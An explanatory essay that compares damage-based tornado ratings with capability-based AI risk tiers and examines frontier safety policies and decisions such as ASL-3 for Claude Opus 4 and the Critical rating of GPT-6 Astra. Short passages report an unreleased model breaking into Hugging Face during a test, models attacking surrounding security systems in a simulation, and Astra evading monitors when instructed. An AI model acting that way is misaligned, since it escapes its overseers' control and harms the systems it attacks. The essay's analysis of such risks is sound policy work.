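# Rating AI systems by observed damage or by capability

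## How does the Fujita scale work, and what would it mean to rate AI the same way?

The Fujita scale rates a tornado, once it is over, by the damage it left behind. The meteorologist T. Theodore Fujita introduced it in 1971, and the United States has used a revised version, the Enhanced Fujita (EF) scale, since February 2007. Ratings run from EF0, for light damage, to EF5, for the most complete destruction.

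AI developers and governments sort AI systems into risk tiers that determine which safeguards each system must have. They can assign tiers by capability, meaning what a system can do when testers try to get the most out of it, or by observed damage, meaning harm that has already happened and can be traced at least partly to an AI system. Tornado ratings are a long-running example of rating by damage, and meteorologists have closely studied the errors in those ratings.

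### How surveyors rate a tornado

Fujita wanted to sort tornadoes by intensity and assign each one a wind speed. Instruments almost never measured the wind inside a tornado, so he estimated its speed from the damage, reasoning that it takes a stronger wind to flatten a wall than to peel off shingles. Under the revised scale, a survey team from the National Weather Service follows the tornado's path and matches each damaged object to one of 28 damage indicators, which are standard types of building or vegetation, such as a small barn, a motel or a tree. For each object, the team then picks a degree of damage, a numbered description of how badly that kind of object has failed. A table lists the expected wind speed for each degree, assuming typical construction, with a lower bound for weak construction and an upper bound for strong construction. Finally, the team converts the wind speed into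 a rating.

*The Enhanced Fujita Scale (EF Scale)*, a guide from the US government's Storm Prediction Center, uses the example of a house with brick veneer siding that has lost most of its ground-floor walls. The house is damage indicator 2, a one- or two-family residence, at degree of damage 8. The table gives an expected wind of 152 mph for that damage, with bounds of 127 and 178. EF3 covers winds from 136 to 165 mph, so the house points to an EF3 tornado. In the neighboring rows of the table, the rating rises as more of the house is destroyed.

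| Damage to a one- or two-family house | Lower bound (mph) | Expected (mph) | Upper bound (mph) | Rating at expected speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6: large parts of the roof gone, most walls standing | 104 | 122 | 142 | EF2 |
| 7: exterior walls collapsed | 113 | 132 | 153 | EF2 |
| 8: most walls collapsed, small interior rooms standing | 127 | 152 | 178 | EF3 |
| 9: all walls collapsed | 142 | 170 | 198 | EF4 |
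| 10: well-built house destroyed, slab swept clean | 165 | 200 | 220 | EF4 |

The rating depends heavily on how well the house was built. For the example house, surveyors can lower the wind estimate to 127 mph (EF2) if the construction was poor, or raise it to 178 mph (EF4) if the house was unusually strong. The same wreckage can therefore fit three different ratings, and the surveyors have to judge from what remains how strong the house was. Official guidance settles some cases. The Government of Canada's *Enhanced Fujita scale damage indicators and degrees of damage, chapter 2* specifies the lower bound when an unanchored modular home has shifted off its foundation, and recommends leaning toward the upper bound for some kinds of roof damage if the roof slopes on all sides.

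The wind speeds in the table are judgments too. The Storm Prediction Center warns that they are "wind estimates (not measurements)". A panel of engineers and meteorologists provided them, without experiments on houses. For the scale's founding document, from Texas Tech University, six Weather Service staff rated the collapsed-wall description on the old Fujita scale. Four chose F3 and two chose F4.

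Some tornadoes hit nothing that a surveyor can use to rate them. The Storm Prediction Center lists this among the original scale's weaknesses, with the example of a tornado three-quarters of a mile wide that misses every structure. For years the Weather Service rated some unsurveyed tornadoes F0 or EF0 by default, so the records don't distinguish them from tornadoes that were found to be weak. Since 2016 surveyors have had a separate label, EFU, for "unknown", and about 3 percent of rated tornadoes now carry it. WDRB (2025), a Kentucky television station, described a typical case in Jackson County, Indiana, where video showed a tornado ten yards wide moving along a highway. It damaged nothing, so nobody could estimate its wind speed.

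### Damage as a wind gauge

Surveyors use damage to buildings to estimate a tornado's wind speed. This works only if the tornado hits a building, and a destroyed building can't show whether the wind was stronger than it took to destroy it. After a tornado destroyed much of Moore, Oklahoma, in 1999, engineers pointed out that many homes can withstand winds of only about 100 mph, so the loss of most of such a house couldn't show that the wind had exceeded 200 mph. The original scale had assigned F5 damage to winds of 261 to 318 mph. Engineers concluded that much slower winds could cause the same damage, and the revised scale starts EF5 just above 200 mph.

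A tornado's rating also leaves out most of what people mean by the harm it did. It reflects the most severe damage along the path, not the total damage or the number of deaths. The tornadoes that struck Joplin, Missouri, in 2011 and Enderlin, North Dakota, in June 2025 were both rated EF5. The Joplin tornado killed 161 people and caused about $3 billion of insured losses, according to *Kinetic Energy of Tornadoes in the United States*, while the Enderlin tornado killed three, according to PBS's *Weather Service upgrades deadly tornado in North Dakota to an EF5* (2025).

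### How far damage understates the wind

Researchers have used mobile radar to check some of the ratings. *Supercell tornadoes are much stronger and wider than damage-based ratings indicate* (Wurman, Kosiba and colleagues, 2021) reports low-level winds mapped by truck-mounted radars in 120 tornadoes on the US Plains between 1995 and 2006. All came from supercells, the rotating thunderstorms that produce the most intense tornadoes. The team found official ratings to compare for 82 of the tornadoes.

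The official ratings averaged 1.2 to 1.5 categories below the radar's, a difference of about 20 meters per second, or 45 mph. Depending on how the team filtered the data for height and resolution, 77 to 86 percent of the tornadoes were rated at least one category too low, and at most 6 percent were rated too high. Radar measured EF4 or EF5 winds in at least a fifth of all the tornadoes, but the Weather Service had put only 7 percent of the matched ones in those categories. In the most striking case, a small tornado with winds of 82 meters per second (about 183 mph, or EF4) crossed open country in Nebraska on May 22, 2004 and was officially rated EF0.

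Wurman and colleagues consider several reasons to doubt that the gap is this large. Radar crews chase the most promising storms, so the tornadoes they measure are stronger than average, but this cannot explain a gap between two ratings of the same tornado. The default EF0 ratings exaggerate the difference in categories, but among the 45 tornadoes that the Weather Service had rated EF1 or higher, the wind speeds still differed by 19 meters per second. A harder problem is that the radar sometimes measures gusts lasting less than a second, and engineers do not know well how long a gust must last to bring down a wall. Some of the gap may come from comparing these brief gusts with winds that last long enough to cause damage.

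The Plains also have few buildings, and Wurman and colleagues expect less underrating where there are more buildings to damage. A later comparison covered more varied country, including the Southeast. *How fast are the fastest winds on Earth?*, from the National Severe Storms Laboratory (NSSL), describes how researchers compared fixed-radar data with damage surveys for 105 tornadoes between 2011 and 2023. The radar wind estimates were often higher than the damage-based ones, and the difference grew with the intensity of the tornado. The researchers acknowledge that the relation between radar winds and EF winds remains uncertain. If the pattern holds, though, damage is least reliable as a measure of the strongest tornadoes, which matter most.

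The best-known example is the tornado near El Reno, Oklahoma, on May 31, 2013, which killed eight people, all in vehicles. It reached a width of 2.6 miles, the widest on record, and a research radar measured winds of at least 295 mph close to the ground. Those winds blew in small vortices circling inside the main funnel, and according to the National Weather Service, none of the strongest vortices hit a structure. National Geographic recounted that the four surveyors agreed on EF3 while acknowledging that much of the path lay over empty fields. The local Weather Service office then raised the rating to EF5 because of the radar data. The rating later went back to EF3 because Weather Service policy bases ratings on damage on the ground, Global News reported, and the survey had found nothing above EF3.

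El Reno was not an isolated case. *Radar Determined Intense Tornado Frequencies, Wind Profiles and the BEST Tornado Study* (Wurman and Kosiba, 2025) counts more than 30 tornadoes since 1995 with calculated winds above 200 mph, most of which never received the top rating.

After a tornado struck Moore again on May 20, 2013, the United States went twelve years without an EF5. In *Where Have the EF5s Gone?*, Lyza, Brooks and Krocak (2025) asked whether this was luck. Using records going back to 1880, they estimated a 41 percent chance of at least one top-rated tornado in a given year, as reported in FOX Weather's *Absence of EF-5 tornadoes may be because of damage assessments*. The chance of a year without one is therefore 59 percent, and the chance of eleven such years in a row, 2014 through 2024, is 0.59 to the eleventh power, or about 0.3 percent.

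The last row of the table above suggests a better explanation. A house swept off its foundation meant F5 on the old scale but typically means EF4 on the new one. NSSL's *Where Have All the EF5 Tornadoes Gone?* explains that the expected wind for that damage is 200 mph, and EF5 begins above 200. The tornadoes had probably not weakened. The committee that redesigned the scale had raised the level of damage needed for the top rating, and tornadoes stopped receiving it. The researchers think a few adjustments to the wind speeds would make top ratings consistent back to 1880.

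The Enderlin tornado ended the gap only after its rating was revised. Surveyors first rated it EF3 because no damage indicator supported a higher rating. The tornado had derailed 33 train cars and thrown an empty tanker car, weighing about 72,000 pounds, more than 145 meters, but train cars are not among the scale's 28 indicators. Researchers in Canada had recently published a method for estimating wind speed from the flight of large, compact objects, and had found that throwing one more than 50 meters generally takes EF5 winds. Western University's *CSSL/NTP assists NWS with rating historic EF5 tornado in US* (2025) reports that the Weather Service used this method on the same wreckage to help estimate winds of more than 210 mph, and announced the EF5 rating in October, over three months after the June tornado.

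### The hurricane scale

Hurricanes get their ratings the other way round. The Saffir–Simpson scale puts a hurricane in Category 1 to 5 according to its maximum sustained wind. Forecasters can do this because a hurricane is large and lasts for days, which gives aircraft and satellites time to take its measure. The category therefore exists before landfall, when people can still leave. It also doesn't depend on what is in the way: a Category 5 hurricane that stays far out at sea is still a Category 5, though it may harm nobody, while a tornado that crosses an empty field may get no number at all. (Seismologists keep both kinds of scale, one for the size of an earthquake and one for its effects at a given place.)

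A rating that measures the hazard directly covers only what someone chose to measure. The Saffir–Simpson category is based on wind speed and leaves out storm surge and rainfall, so a slow, wet Category 1 hurricane can do more harm than a fast, dry Category 3. Some forecasters have criticized the scale. Yanez (2026), for example, called for an update like the one the tornado scale received in *Should hurricanes be rated differently?*

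### What "rating by damage" could mean for AI

An AI model is a program trained on large amounts of data, such as a language model that writes text and code. An AI system is a model plus the software through which people use it. To learn what a model can do, developers often start with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A capability test can go further and check whether the model can do one particular dangerous thing, such as help a novice make a known biological weapon. The testers may give the model tools and many attempts. Benchmarks and capability tests can measure a model before it causes damage, much as forecasters can measure a hurricane while it is still at sea. A threshold is the point at which a system moves into a higher tier or some duty begins.

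The counterpart of the wrecked house is an incident, an event in which an AI system contributed to actual harm. For example, it is an incident if an AI agent, a system that takes actions on its own, deletes a hospital's appointment records and patients miss their treatment. If a technician restores the records from a backup before any patient arrives, the deletion is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but caused little or none.

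Rating AI systems by damage could serve either of two purposes. One is to use damage as Fujita did, as evidence of something that can't be observed directly. Investigators would infer what a system is able to do from what it did, how much help it had from people and how well defended its target was. The other is to treat the harm itself as what matters, so that a system that has caused deaths or financial losses belongs in a higher tier for that reason alone. Severity scales for AI incidents grade harm this way.

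Rating an AI system by what an incident shows about its capability can give the opposite result from rating it by the harm done. If an AI agent broke into a very well-defended bank, reached only an empty test server, and stopped, the break-in would be alarming evidence of capability, because few attackers could have managed it, but it would cause almost no harm. If criminals used a cheap voice-imitation tool to defraud a million people of $200 each, the total loss would be $200 million, but the tool would not have shown any advanced ability. The two approaches differ most on near misses, which can be excellent evidence of capability but by definition involve little or no harm.

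Unlike a tornado, which is over before surveyors rate it, an AI model remains in use after an incident, perhaps by more people and for new purposes, and its tier is supposed to decide how they may use it. A rating can't change what a tornado did, but it can affect later safety because tornado ratings feed into the hazard estimates behind building standards. Ratings that are too low can leave new houses too weak, and Wurman and colleagues warn that the standards may need to rise because past ratings were too low.

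### The same hazard with different damage

A simple model, borrowed from the way people analyze natural disasters, shows why damage is hard to read. It treats expected damage, the average over many possible years, as a product of four factors:

expected damage = hazard × exposure × vulnerability × share let through

For an AI model that can break into office computer networks, the hazard is how much harm one successful break-in does, say $100,000. Exposure is how many networks attackers try to break into with the model's help in a year. Vulnerability is the fraction of those networks whose own defenses would fail. The last factor is the share of attacks that the model's safeguards let through, for example because a filter misclassifies the user's request. The figures below are invented, and Model B is ten times as hazardous as Model A.

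| Case | Hazard | Exposure | Vulnerability | Share let through | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, limited trial | $100,000 | 50 | 0.2 | 0.1 | $100,000 |
| Model A, public release | $100,000 | 20,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 | $40 million |
| Model A, public release, users learn to evade the filter | $100,000 | 20,000 | 0.2 | 0.5 | $200 million |
| Model A, public release, most networks fix their flaws | $100,000 | 20,000 | 0.02 | 0.1 | $4 million |
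| Model B, limited trial, strict safeguards | $1,000,000 | 50 | 0.2 | 0.01 | $100,000 |

Model A is the same in the first four rows, yet the damage varies by a factor of 2,000. Someone who cares about the harm itself may accept that, since $200 million is a worse outcome than $100,000 whatever the cause. But it is a serious problem for someone who wants to infer the hazard, because they have to divide the damage by the other three factors, and any error in those factors carries over into the estimate. Model B, for example, did $100,000 of damage in its trial. An investigator who thinks its safeguards let through 10 percent of attacks, when the true figure is 1 percent, will put the hazard at $100,000 instead of $1 million and conclude that Model B is no more dangerous than Model A. The same error occurred with wind at El Reno, where no buildings were exposed to the strongest vortices, so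 surveyors could not infer the strength of those winds from the damage.

When there is no damage, the calculation cannot distinguish a harmless model from a dangerous one that few people have used. Surveyors use EFU for such cases. A regulator who put every AI system with a clean record in the lowest tier would be repeating the old practice of defaulting to EF0.

The formula is a bookkeeping device and shouldn't be relied on too heavily, partly because its factors are not independent. A more capable model may attract more users, including criminals, and may be better at getting around its targets' defenses, so a rise in hazard can raise the other factors too. Human attackers, unlike tornadoes, also seek out the weakest targets. Expected damage is also an average, which can hide rare disasters. A system with a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster, and no other way of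 causing harm, has an expected damage of $100 million a year, but about a 90 percent chance of leaving no damage to survey in its first ten years.

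## How do AI developers turn test results into risk tiers?

Leading AI developers write their safety policies mainly to prevent rare disasters of that kind. A frontier safety policy is a published document in which a developer explains how it will test its most advanced models and what it will do if the results are dangerous. Any such policy needs thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes four ways to define them in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

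### Compute, capability, risk and outcome

A compute threshold classifies a model by how much computation went into training it. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations counts by default as posing "systemic risk". Developers can easily measure computation, and so far models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. But training methods keep improving, so a small model may acquire dangerous abilities while staying below the threshold. Testers may also spend their time on large models that turn out to be harmless. The Forum recommends using compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

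A model crosses a capability threshold when it can do a specific dangerous thing, such as give clear instructions for making a lethal, transmissible pathogen. A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated probability and severity of harm. Aviation regulators use risk thresholds when they cap the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can do this because they have long records of failures and know how aircraft fail, while AI developers have little historical data and may face new kinds of failure.

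A developer sets an outcome threshold by choosing a catastrophe to prevent, describing ways someone could use a model to cause it, and testing whether the model would make any of them possible. Meta took this approach in its February 2025 policy.

In the formula for expected damage above, a capability test measures the hazard, and compute is a rough proxy for it. To apply a risk threshold, a developer would also have to estimate exposure, vulnerability and the share of attacks that get past its safeguards. Capability is more closely linked to risk than compute is, and easier to measure than risk itself, which explains why the Forum found capability thresholds to be the most common. The Forum acknowledges that a capability threshold used alone can fail to account for how people will use the system.

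None of the four is a damage threshold. A developer can apply any of them to a model that has never harmed anyone.

### How one decision works, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the process in detail. In a May 2026 document about its legal duties, OpenAI (2026) still described the April 2025 version as "the foundation" of its approach. One danger the framework covers, a model that helps an amateur make a known biological weapon, shows how the steps fit together.

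The process begins with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A danger gets its own tiers only if it meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible causal path from the capability to the harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
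- The harm would be severe.
- The harm is new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at that scale or for that cost with the tools of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI judges that biological weapons meet all five criteria. It dropped political persuasion from the framework in 2025 because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. Nuclear weapons are on a secondary list of research topics, partly because nobody can fully study them outside classified settings. A very grave danger can therefore have no tier because developers don't yet know how to test for it.

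OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, while a model with Critical capability could open an unprecedented route. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic training "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, which means help beyond what they could have found with the tools of 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, a new model that gives such help is rated High even if a rival's chatbot already gives the same help.

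Then testers try to find out what a determined attacker could get from the model. They use a version that almost never refuses, run it at its strongest settings, and give it the best supporting software available. If OpenAI plans to release the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior), testers may also retrain it for the harmful task. Automated tests cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the release of the agent. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. It can then run slower studies, such as laboratory experiments or attempts by experts to misuse the model. OpenAI treats each round of test results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out.

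Developers also want some margin, so that a model doesn't cross a threshold between two rounds of testing. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning before a model reaches the dangerous level. Anthropic's policy originally specified a sixfold buffer. The company removed the number in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure.

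Developers use judgment as well as test scores to assign a tier. At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads a report on the model's capabilities. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for more evidence. The group considers the quality of the tests as well as their results. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

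If the model has reached High, staff write a second report, on safeguards. They list how releasing the model could lead to the harm, match each pathway to safeguards, test how well they work, and estimate the remaining risk. For the amateur bioweapon maker, OpenAI might train the model to refuse, monitor conversations for users who get past the refusals, and limit the most sensitive abilities to people it has reason to trust. OpenAI commits not to release the model until the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it does not put a number on "sufficiently". A risk threshold would provide one, but it would be usable only if the risk could be estimated well enough.

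The last step is approval. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. Anthropic gives the final decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints directors, must also approve if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Google assigns approval to the "appropriate governance function". Outside experts can test models and give advice, but all three companies make the final decision internally.

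### Where the three companies draw their lines

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on July 8, 2026, has thresholds for weapons, for AI research, and for AI systems that could sabotage important institutions that rely on them. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, has "critical capability levels" for severe risks and lower "tracked capability levels" for significant ones. The table compares the three companies' thresholds for biology, cybersecurity and AI research.

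| Area | Company and level | A model reaches the level if it… | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | OpenAI, High | helps novices "create known biological or chemical threats" | Strong security; safeguards against misuse before release |
| Biology | OpenAI, Critical | helps an expert develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or makes a biological threat without human help | Halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
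| Biology | Anthropic, non-novel weapons | can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use weapons | ASL-3 protections (described below) or better |
| Biology | Anthropic, novel weapons | can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed | Equally strong protections over a wider set of uses; advice to policymakers |
| Biology | Google, tracked | creates a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm" | Assessment of the remaining risk before release |
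| Biology | Google, critical | helps attackers enough to add "expected harm at severe scale" | The same assessment plus a safety case, a structured argument that release is safe; security level 2+ |
| Cyber | OpenAI, High | automates attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and use of important flaws | Strong security; safeguards before release and before large-scale internal use |
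| Cyber | OpenAI, Critical | finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or carries out novel attacks by itself | Halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Cyber | Anthropic | (no threshold) | – |
| Cyber | Google, critical | helps with "high impact cyber attacks" enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Safety case before release; security level 2+ |
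| AI research | OpenAI, High | is worth a "mid-career research engineer assistant" for every OpenAI researcher | Strong security |
| AI research | OpenAI, Critical | is "capable of recursively self improving" | Halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| AI research | Anthropic, automated R&D | could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security projects; logs of all critical development work; outside review of risk reports |
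| AI research | Google, acceleration | "has been used to accelerate AI development" well beyond historical rates | Safety case before release or high-risk internal use; security level 3 |
| AI research | Google, automation | can "fully automate the work of any team" improving AI at Google | The same safety case; security level 4 |

Google's security levels follow a scale from the research organization RAND, where higher levels protect against more capable thieves. Google presents them as recommendations for the whole industry and allows itself to use less security in some cases, such as when comparable models elsewhere have weaker protection.

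The thresholds are less alike than the table makes them look. OpenAI mostly describes tasks, such as finding an unknown software flaw and exploiting it. Google's levels for weapons and cyberattacks depend on how much expected harm a model would add compared with a world without generative AI. To apply them, its staff have to think about who the attackers are and what they would do, so these levels are partly outcome thresholds, even though Google calls them capability levels. (Some of the AI-research thresholds also depend on an observed speedup, not only on tests.)

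Anthropic takes cyber precautions even though it has no cyber threshold. In June 2026 it released a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model, and one of its executives called the release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Precautions like these are outside the tier system, so no published threshold determines when they begin or end.

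The companies also differ in how firmly a tier binds them. OpenAI's policy for Critical models calls for a halt to development. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. It does not promise to follow those recommendations if other companies do not.

### Anthropic and ASL-3

Anthropic first moved a model into a higher tier on May 22, 2025, the day it released Claude Opus 4. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) then in force committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, and it grouped those measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Earlier models had all run under ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons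 and use them.

Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a higher risk tier because it could not rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold, although it had not found that the model had done so. It had been able to rule this out for every earlier model. Since October 2024, the company had required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough below the threshold before assigning it to the lower tier.

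The evidence came from tests of the model's knowledge and from trials with people. In one trial, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Plans written with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as the internet-only plans. For Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released on the same day, the ratio was about 1.7, and Anthropic kept that model at ASL-2. The trial measured only the quality of written plans, and an attacker would need more than a good plan.

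The public had not yet used Opus 4, so there was no record of damage to consult. Anthropic described the protections as precautionary and said it might relax them if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

Anthropic's new safeguards against misuse included classifiers, smaller AI programs that check a conversation and block dangerous content. Trusted users such as biologists could get exemptions. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, ways to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. To prevent theft, it tightened security, partly by limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights.

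On May 14, eight days before the release, Anthropic revised the policy's security standard so that ASL-3 no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skills to steal a model. According to the changelog in Anthropic's current policy, the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and a jailbreak that works on almost any request was more likely to cause that than theft. The argument is reasonable, but the company defined the tier, decided when a model belonged in it, and could change its requirements just before they applied.

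### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI first made a decision about a Critical model in August 2026. A few days of internal testing had shown large gains in coding and cybersecurity in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, the company concluded from these results and experts' views that it could not rule out Critical capability. Its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

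OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and testing. Axios reported that OpenAI also voluntarily informed the White House, and that it might be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber risk.

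The pause was narrower than the halt the framework prescribes for Critical models, because Astra work that met the new requirements could continue. OpenAI could argue that the halt did not yet apply, since it had so far found only that Astra *might* be Critical. The framework was also out of date. In April 2025, OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached Critical. On August 18, 2026, eleven days after the Astra announcement, the company said the framework needed to change, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way.

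The breach in that headline happened some weeks earlier, when another unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test. In response, OpenAI paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes both the breach and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down. Astra had no part in the breach, and its tier depended on tests and expert opinion, but the stricter controls around it were partly a response to that incident.

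OpenAI then gathered more evidence, and on September 1 it classified Astra as Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra's training data might have included information about those flaws, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra took control of the software much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol had. In the process, it discovered and used two zero-days, flaws that the software's maintainers did not know about.

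Experts then had Astra attack a well-defended browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a web page file. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

The attacks worked on real software, so they are strong evidence of a dangerous capability and much more direct evidence than a graded plan. But the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the published examples cover a browser and an operating system, so OpenAI's experts had to judge whether Astra could do the same to other critical systems.

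OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after first saying that it might be Critical. In tests with prompts written to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a simulation based on the Hugging Face breach, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. At first OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber uses to a small group of testers.

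OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reported that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and sometimes succeeded in evading the company's monitors when testers told it to. In a correction dated September 9, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI had put the model in its highest cyber tier and released it two days later, relying on a judgment about safeguards that it knew to be imperfect. Under the framework, a Critical rating raises the standard that safeguards have to meet but does not forbid release.

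### The case for acting before any harm

Both companies acted without waiting for anyone to misuse the model in question. The main argument for acting early is that safeguards take time to build. Anthropic could not have designed its classifiers in the hours after a biological attack, and defenses outside the company, such as better disease surveillance, take even longer. The Frontier Model Forum uses this argument to support setting thresholds in advance. It adds that without them, developers would have to weigh benefits and risks case by case, probably under pressure.

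Capability thresholds also let developers start work on safeguards before a model reaches them. OpenAI's framework calls for this work to begin once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and in June 2025 the company published its plans for biological safeguards while its models were still approaching the High threshold.

For the worst harms, there may be no damage record to learn from. OpenAI notes that developers may need safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". A threshold based on damage would give no warning before the first pandemic started with the help of AI. A clean record wouldn't be very reassuring either, since a system that is likely to cause a disaster eventually can still go many years without one.

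Even a small yearly chance of catastrophe could be far too high. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $200 billion, which would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and a year of precautions costs $500 million. The precautions are worth their cost if they reduce the chance of catastrophe that year by more than a quarter of a percentage point. It can therefore make sense to act on "we cannot rule it out", because a false alarm may waste a lot of money but a missed warning could lead to thousands of deaths.

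False alarms have drawbacks, though. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, and expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate users, including people trying to fix security flaws. The argument also assumes that tests can detect dangerous capability early enough, which is open to doubt. It is also hard to tell whether precautions were needed. If nobody ever makes a weapon with the help of Claude Opus 4, that may be because the safeguards worked or because the model could never have helped enough. Anthropic has since made ASL-3 protections its minimum for any model that crosses the threshold for non-novel weapons.

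## Where do safety policies already look at real-world effects?

Anthropic and OpenAI put Claude Opus 4 and Astra in higher tiers because of what tests showed the models could do or might be able to do. Some clauses in developers' policies cover effects outside tests, either harm a model might cause or changes it has already brought about. Nearly all of these clauses rely on forecasts, and the few that depend on an observed change concern the speed of AI progress. A model can meet those few without having harmed anyone.

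### Meta's catastrophes

Meta's policy, the *Frontier AI Framework*, uses outcome thresholds. In the first version, Meta (2025) argued that catastrophes make steadier reference points than capabilities, because the disasters people want to avoid stay much the same while dangerous capabilities change as the technology develops.

One such outcome is an automated break-in at a large, well-protected business. Meta works with experts to write threat scenarios, which describe how someone could use a model to bring the outcome about, and lists the abilities the model would need. Testers check for those abilities and, if the model has them, assess how much difference the model would make to the scenario. Fujita estimated wind speed from observed damage, whereas Meta starts with imagined damage and asks whether a model is powerful enough to cause it.

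In 2025, Meta's policy was to rate a model Critical if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario and the company could not reduce the risk. Each scenario described an essential step toward a catastrophe. Meta reasoned that nobody could use a model to cause the catastrophe unless it got an attacker past that step.

The word "uniquely" made this test hard to meet. Suppose a terrorist group has a 5 percent chance of making a toxin by itself and a 50 percent chance with a model's help. The model makes success ten times as likely, but it doesn't uniquely enable it, because the group might have succeeded alone. Or suppose two companies' models can each guide an amateur through the same difficult step. On a literal reading, neither model uniquely enables the amateur, because the other could give the same help. Meta's next level down, High, could still apply to such models, since it covered any that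 gave "significant uplift" toward a scenario.

The main test in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the first version in April 2026, is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario. Meta defines a substantial contributor as "a material factor" in the outcome, and a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor".

| Level | Test in 2025 | Action in 2025 | Test in 2026 | Action in 2026 |
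|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk | Stop development | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario; or deployment could uniquely enable one, and Meta can't mitigate the risk | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Significant uplift toward a scenario, without enabling it | Do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario | Deploy with mitigations |
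| Moderate | No significant uplift | Release | Could not substantially contribute | Deploy |

The new wording should bring more models into the upper levels, but the actions sound milder, beginning with "develop" where they used to begin with "stop". The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the 2025 policy also required staff to reduce a High model's risk to Moderate, and halted work on a Critical model only until they found adequate mitigations.

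Meta also changed the baseline it uses to decide which outcomes belong on its list. In 2025 an outcome had to be impossible with "existing tools and resources", which could include other companies' chatbots. The 2026 version compares the model with a world without general-purpose AI, so a dangerous ability is no longer excluded because a competitor already sells it. Meta also now assumes that the hypothetical victim of the break-in has the security typical of its kind, rather than following the best security practices.

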